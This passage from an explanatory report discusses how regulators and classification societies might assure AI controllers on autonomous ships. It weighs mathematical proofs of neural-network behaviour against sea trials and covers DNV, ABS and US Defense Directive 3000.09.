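Module K doesn't use proofs, but its documentation includes a permitted range of inputs and the expected outputs, which a verifier needs for a query. A proof also shows whether a component works for a whole set of inputs instead of a sample. The practical obstacle is that verifiers need the network's weights, which may be confidential. An independent laboratory could run the verifier under a confidentiality agreement and give the authority only the result.

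### Classification societies and the US military

Classification societies have begun to address AI. DNV published a recommended practice on assuring AI-enabled systems in 2023, and ABS, its American counterpart, published a guide to autonomous and remote-control functions in 2021. Morgan writes that the societies still have to develop ways to assess software and AI, which differ greatly from the steel and machinery they usually inspect. They may not have to assess a ship that acts entirely alone. Kei (2026), a vice president at ABS, says in *MASS Momentum* that attention has shifted from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. A safety case for such a ship also has to show that the supervisor can notice a problem and step in soon enough, which a person on shore could hardly do with only 4 seconds to spare.

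The US Defense Department's rules for armed vehicles are in Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023. The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic testing during development and in operational conditions. After a change to the system, testers must recheck that its safety features work. The directive doesn't prescribe mathematical proof. It also doesn't apply to unarmed platforms, so it would cover the Navy's three use cases only if the vehicles carried weapons.

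### Should regulators require formal evidence?

Regulators could go further and make proofs a condition of approval. The main reason to do so is that a proof covers rare inputs that no test has tried. Trials can only put an upper limit on the estimated failure rate, and showing that fewer than one encounter in a million ends in a collision would take about 3 million encounters without a collision. No company can run that many at sea, and simulator results apply only to simulated encounters. Requiring proofs might also lead manufacturers to use smaller controllers and simpler fallbacks, which are easier to verify.

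Opponents can reply that companies would prove whatever is easiest. If a rule only required "formal evidence of robustness", a company could choose a pixel change so small that the proof succeeds but is irrelevant to haze or glare. Training for easier proofs can also make a network less accurate, and the proofs take time and computing power. A company with a limited budget might learn more from another month of trials in bad weather.

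The strength of these arguments depends on the component. Verifiers are often fast on a steering network with a few inputs, so requiring a proof would add little work and could reveal commands that trials are unlikely to trigger. The same is true of a shield or a simple fallback controller, although its proof also needs a tested model of the hull. For a large camera detector, no tool can yet prove anything close to "reports every small craft in haze", so a general proof requirement would mostly produce proofs about tiny image changes.

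Regulators could limit the damage by choosing the property to be proved themselves and requiring evidence for every assumption. A good time to try this would be while the MASS Code is still voluntary. Governments could ask some applicants for proofs alongside the usual trials and record every failure and near miss in service. If many of these involve commands that a proof would have ruled out, governments would have good reason to include proofs in the mandatory version. If most come from missed detections, wrong assumptions about the hull or misunderstandings with other crews, the money would be better spent on trials.
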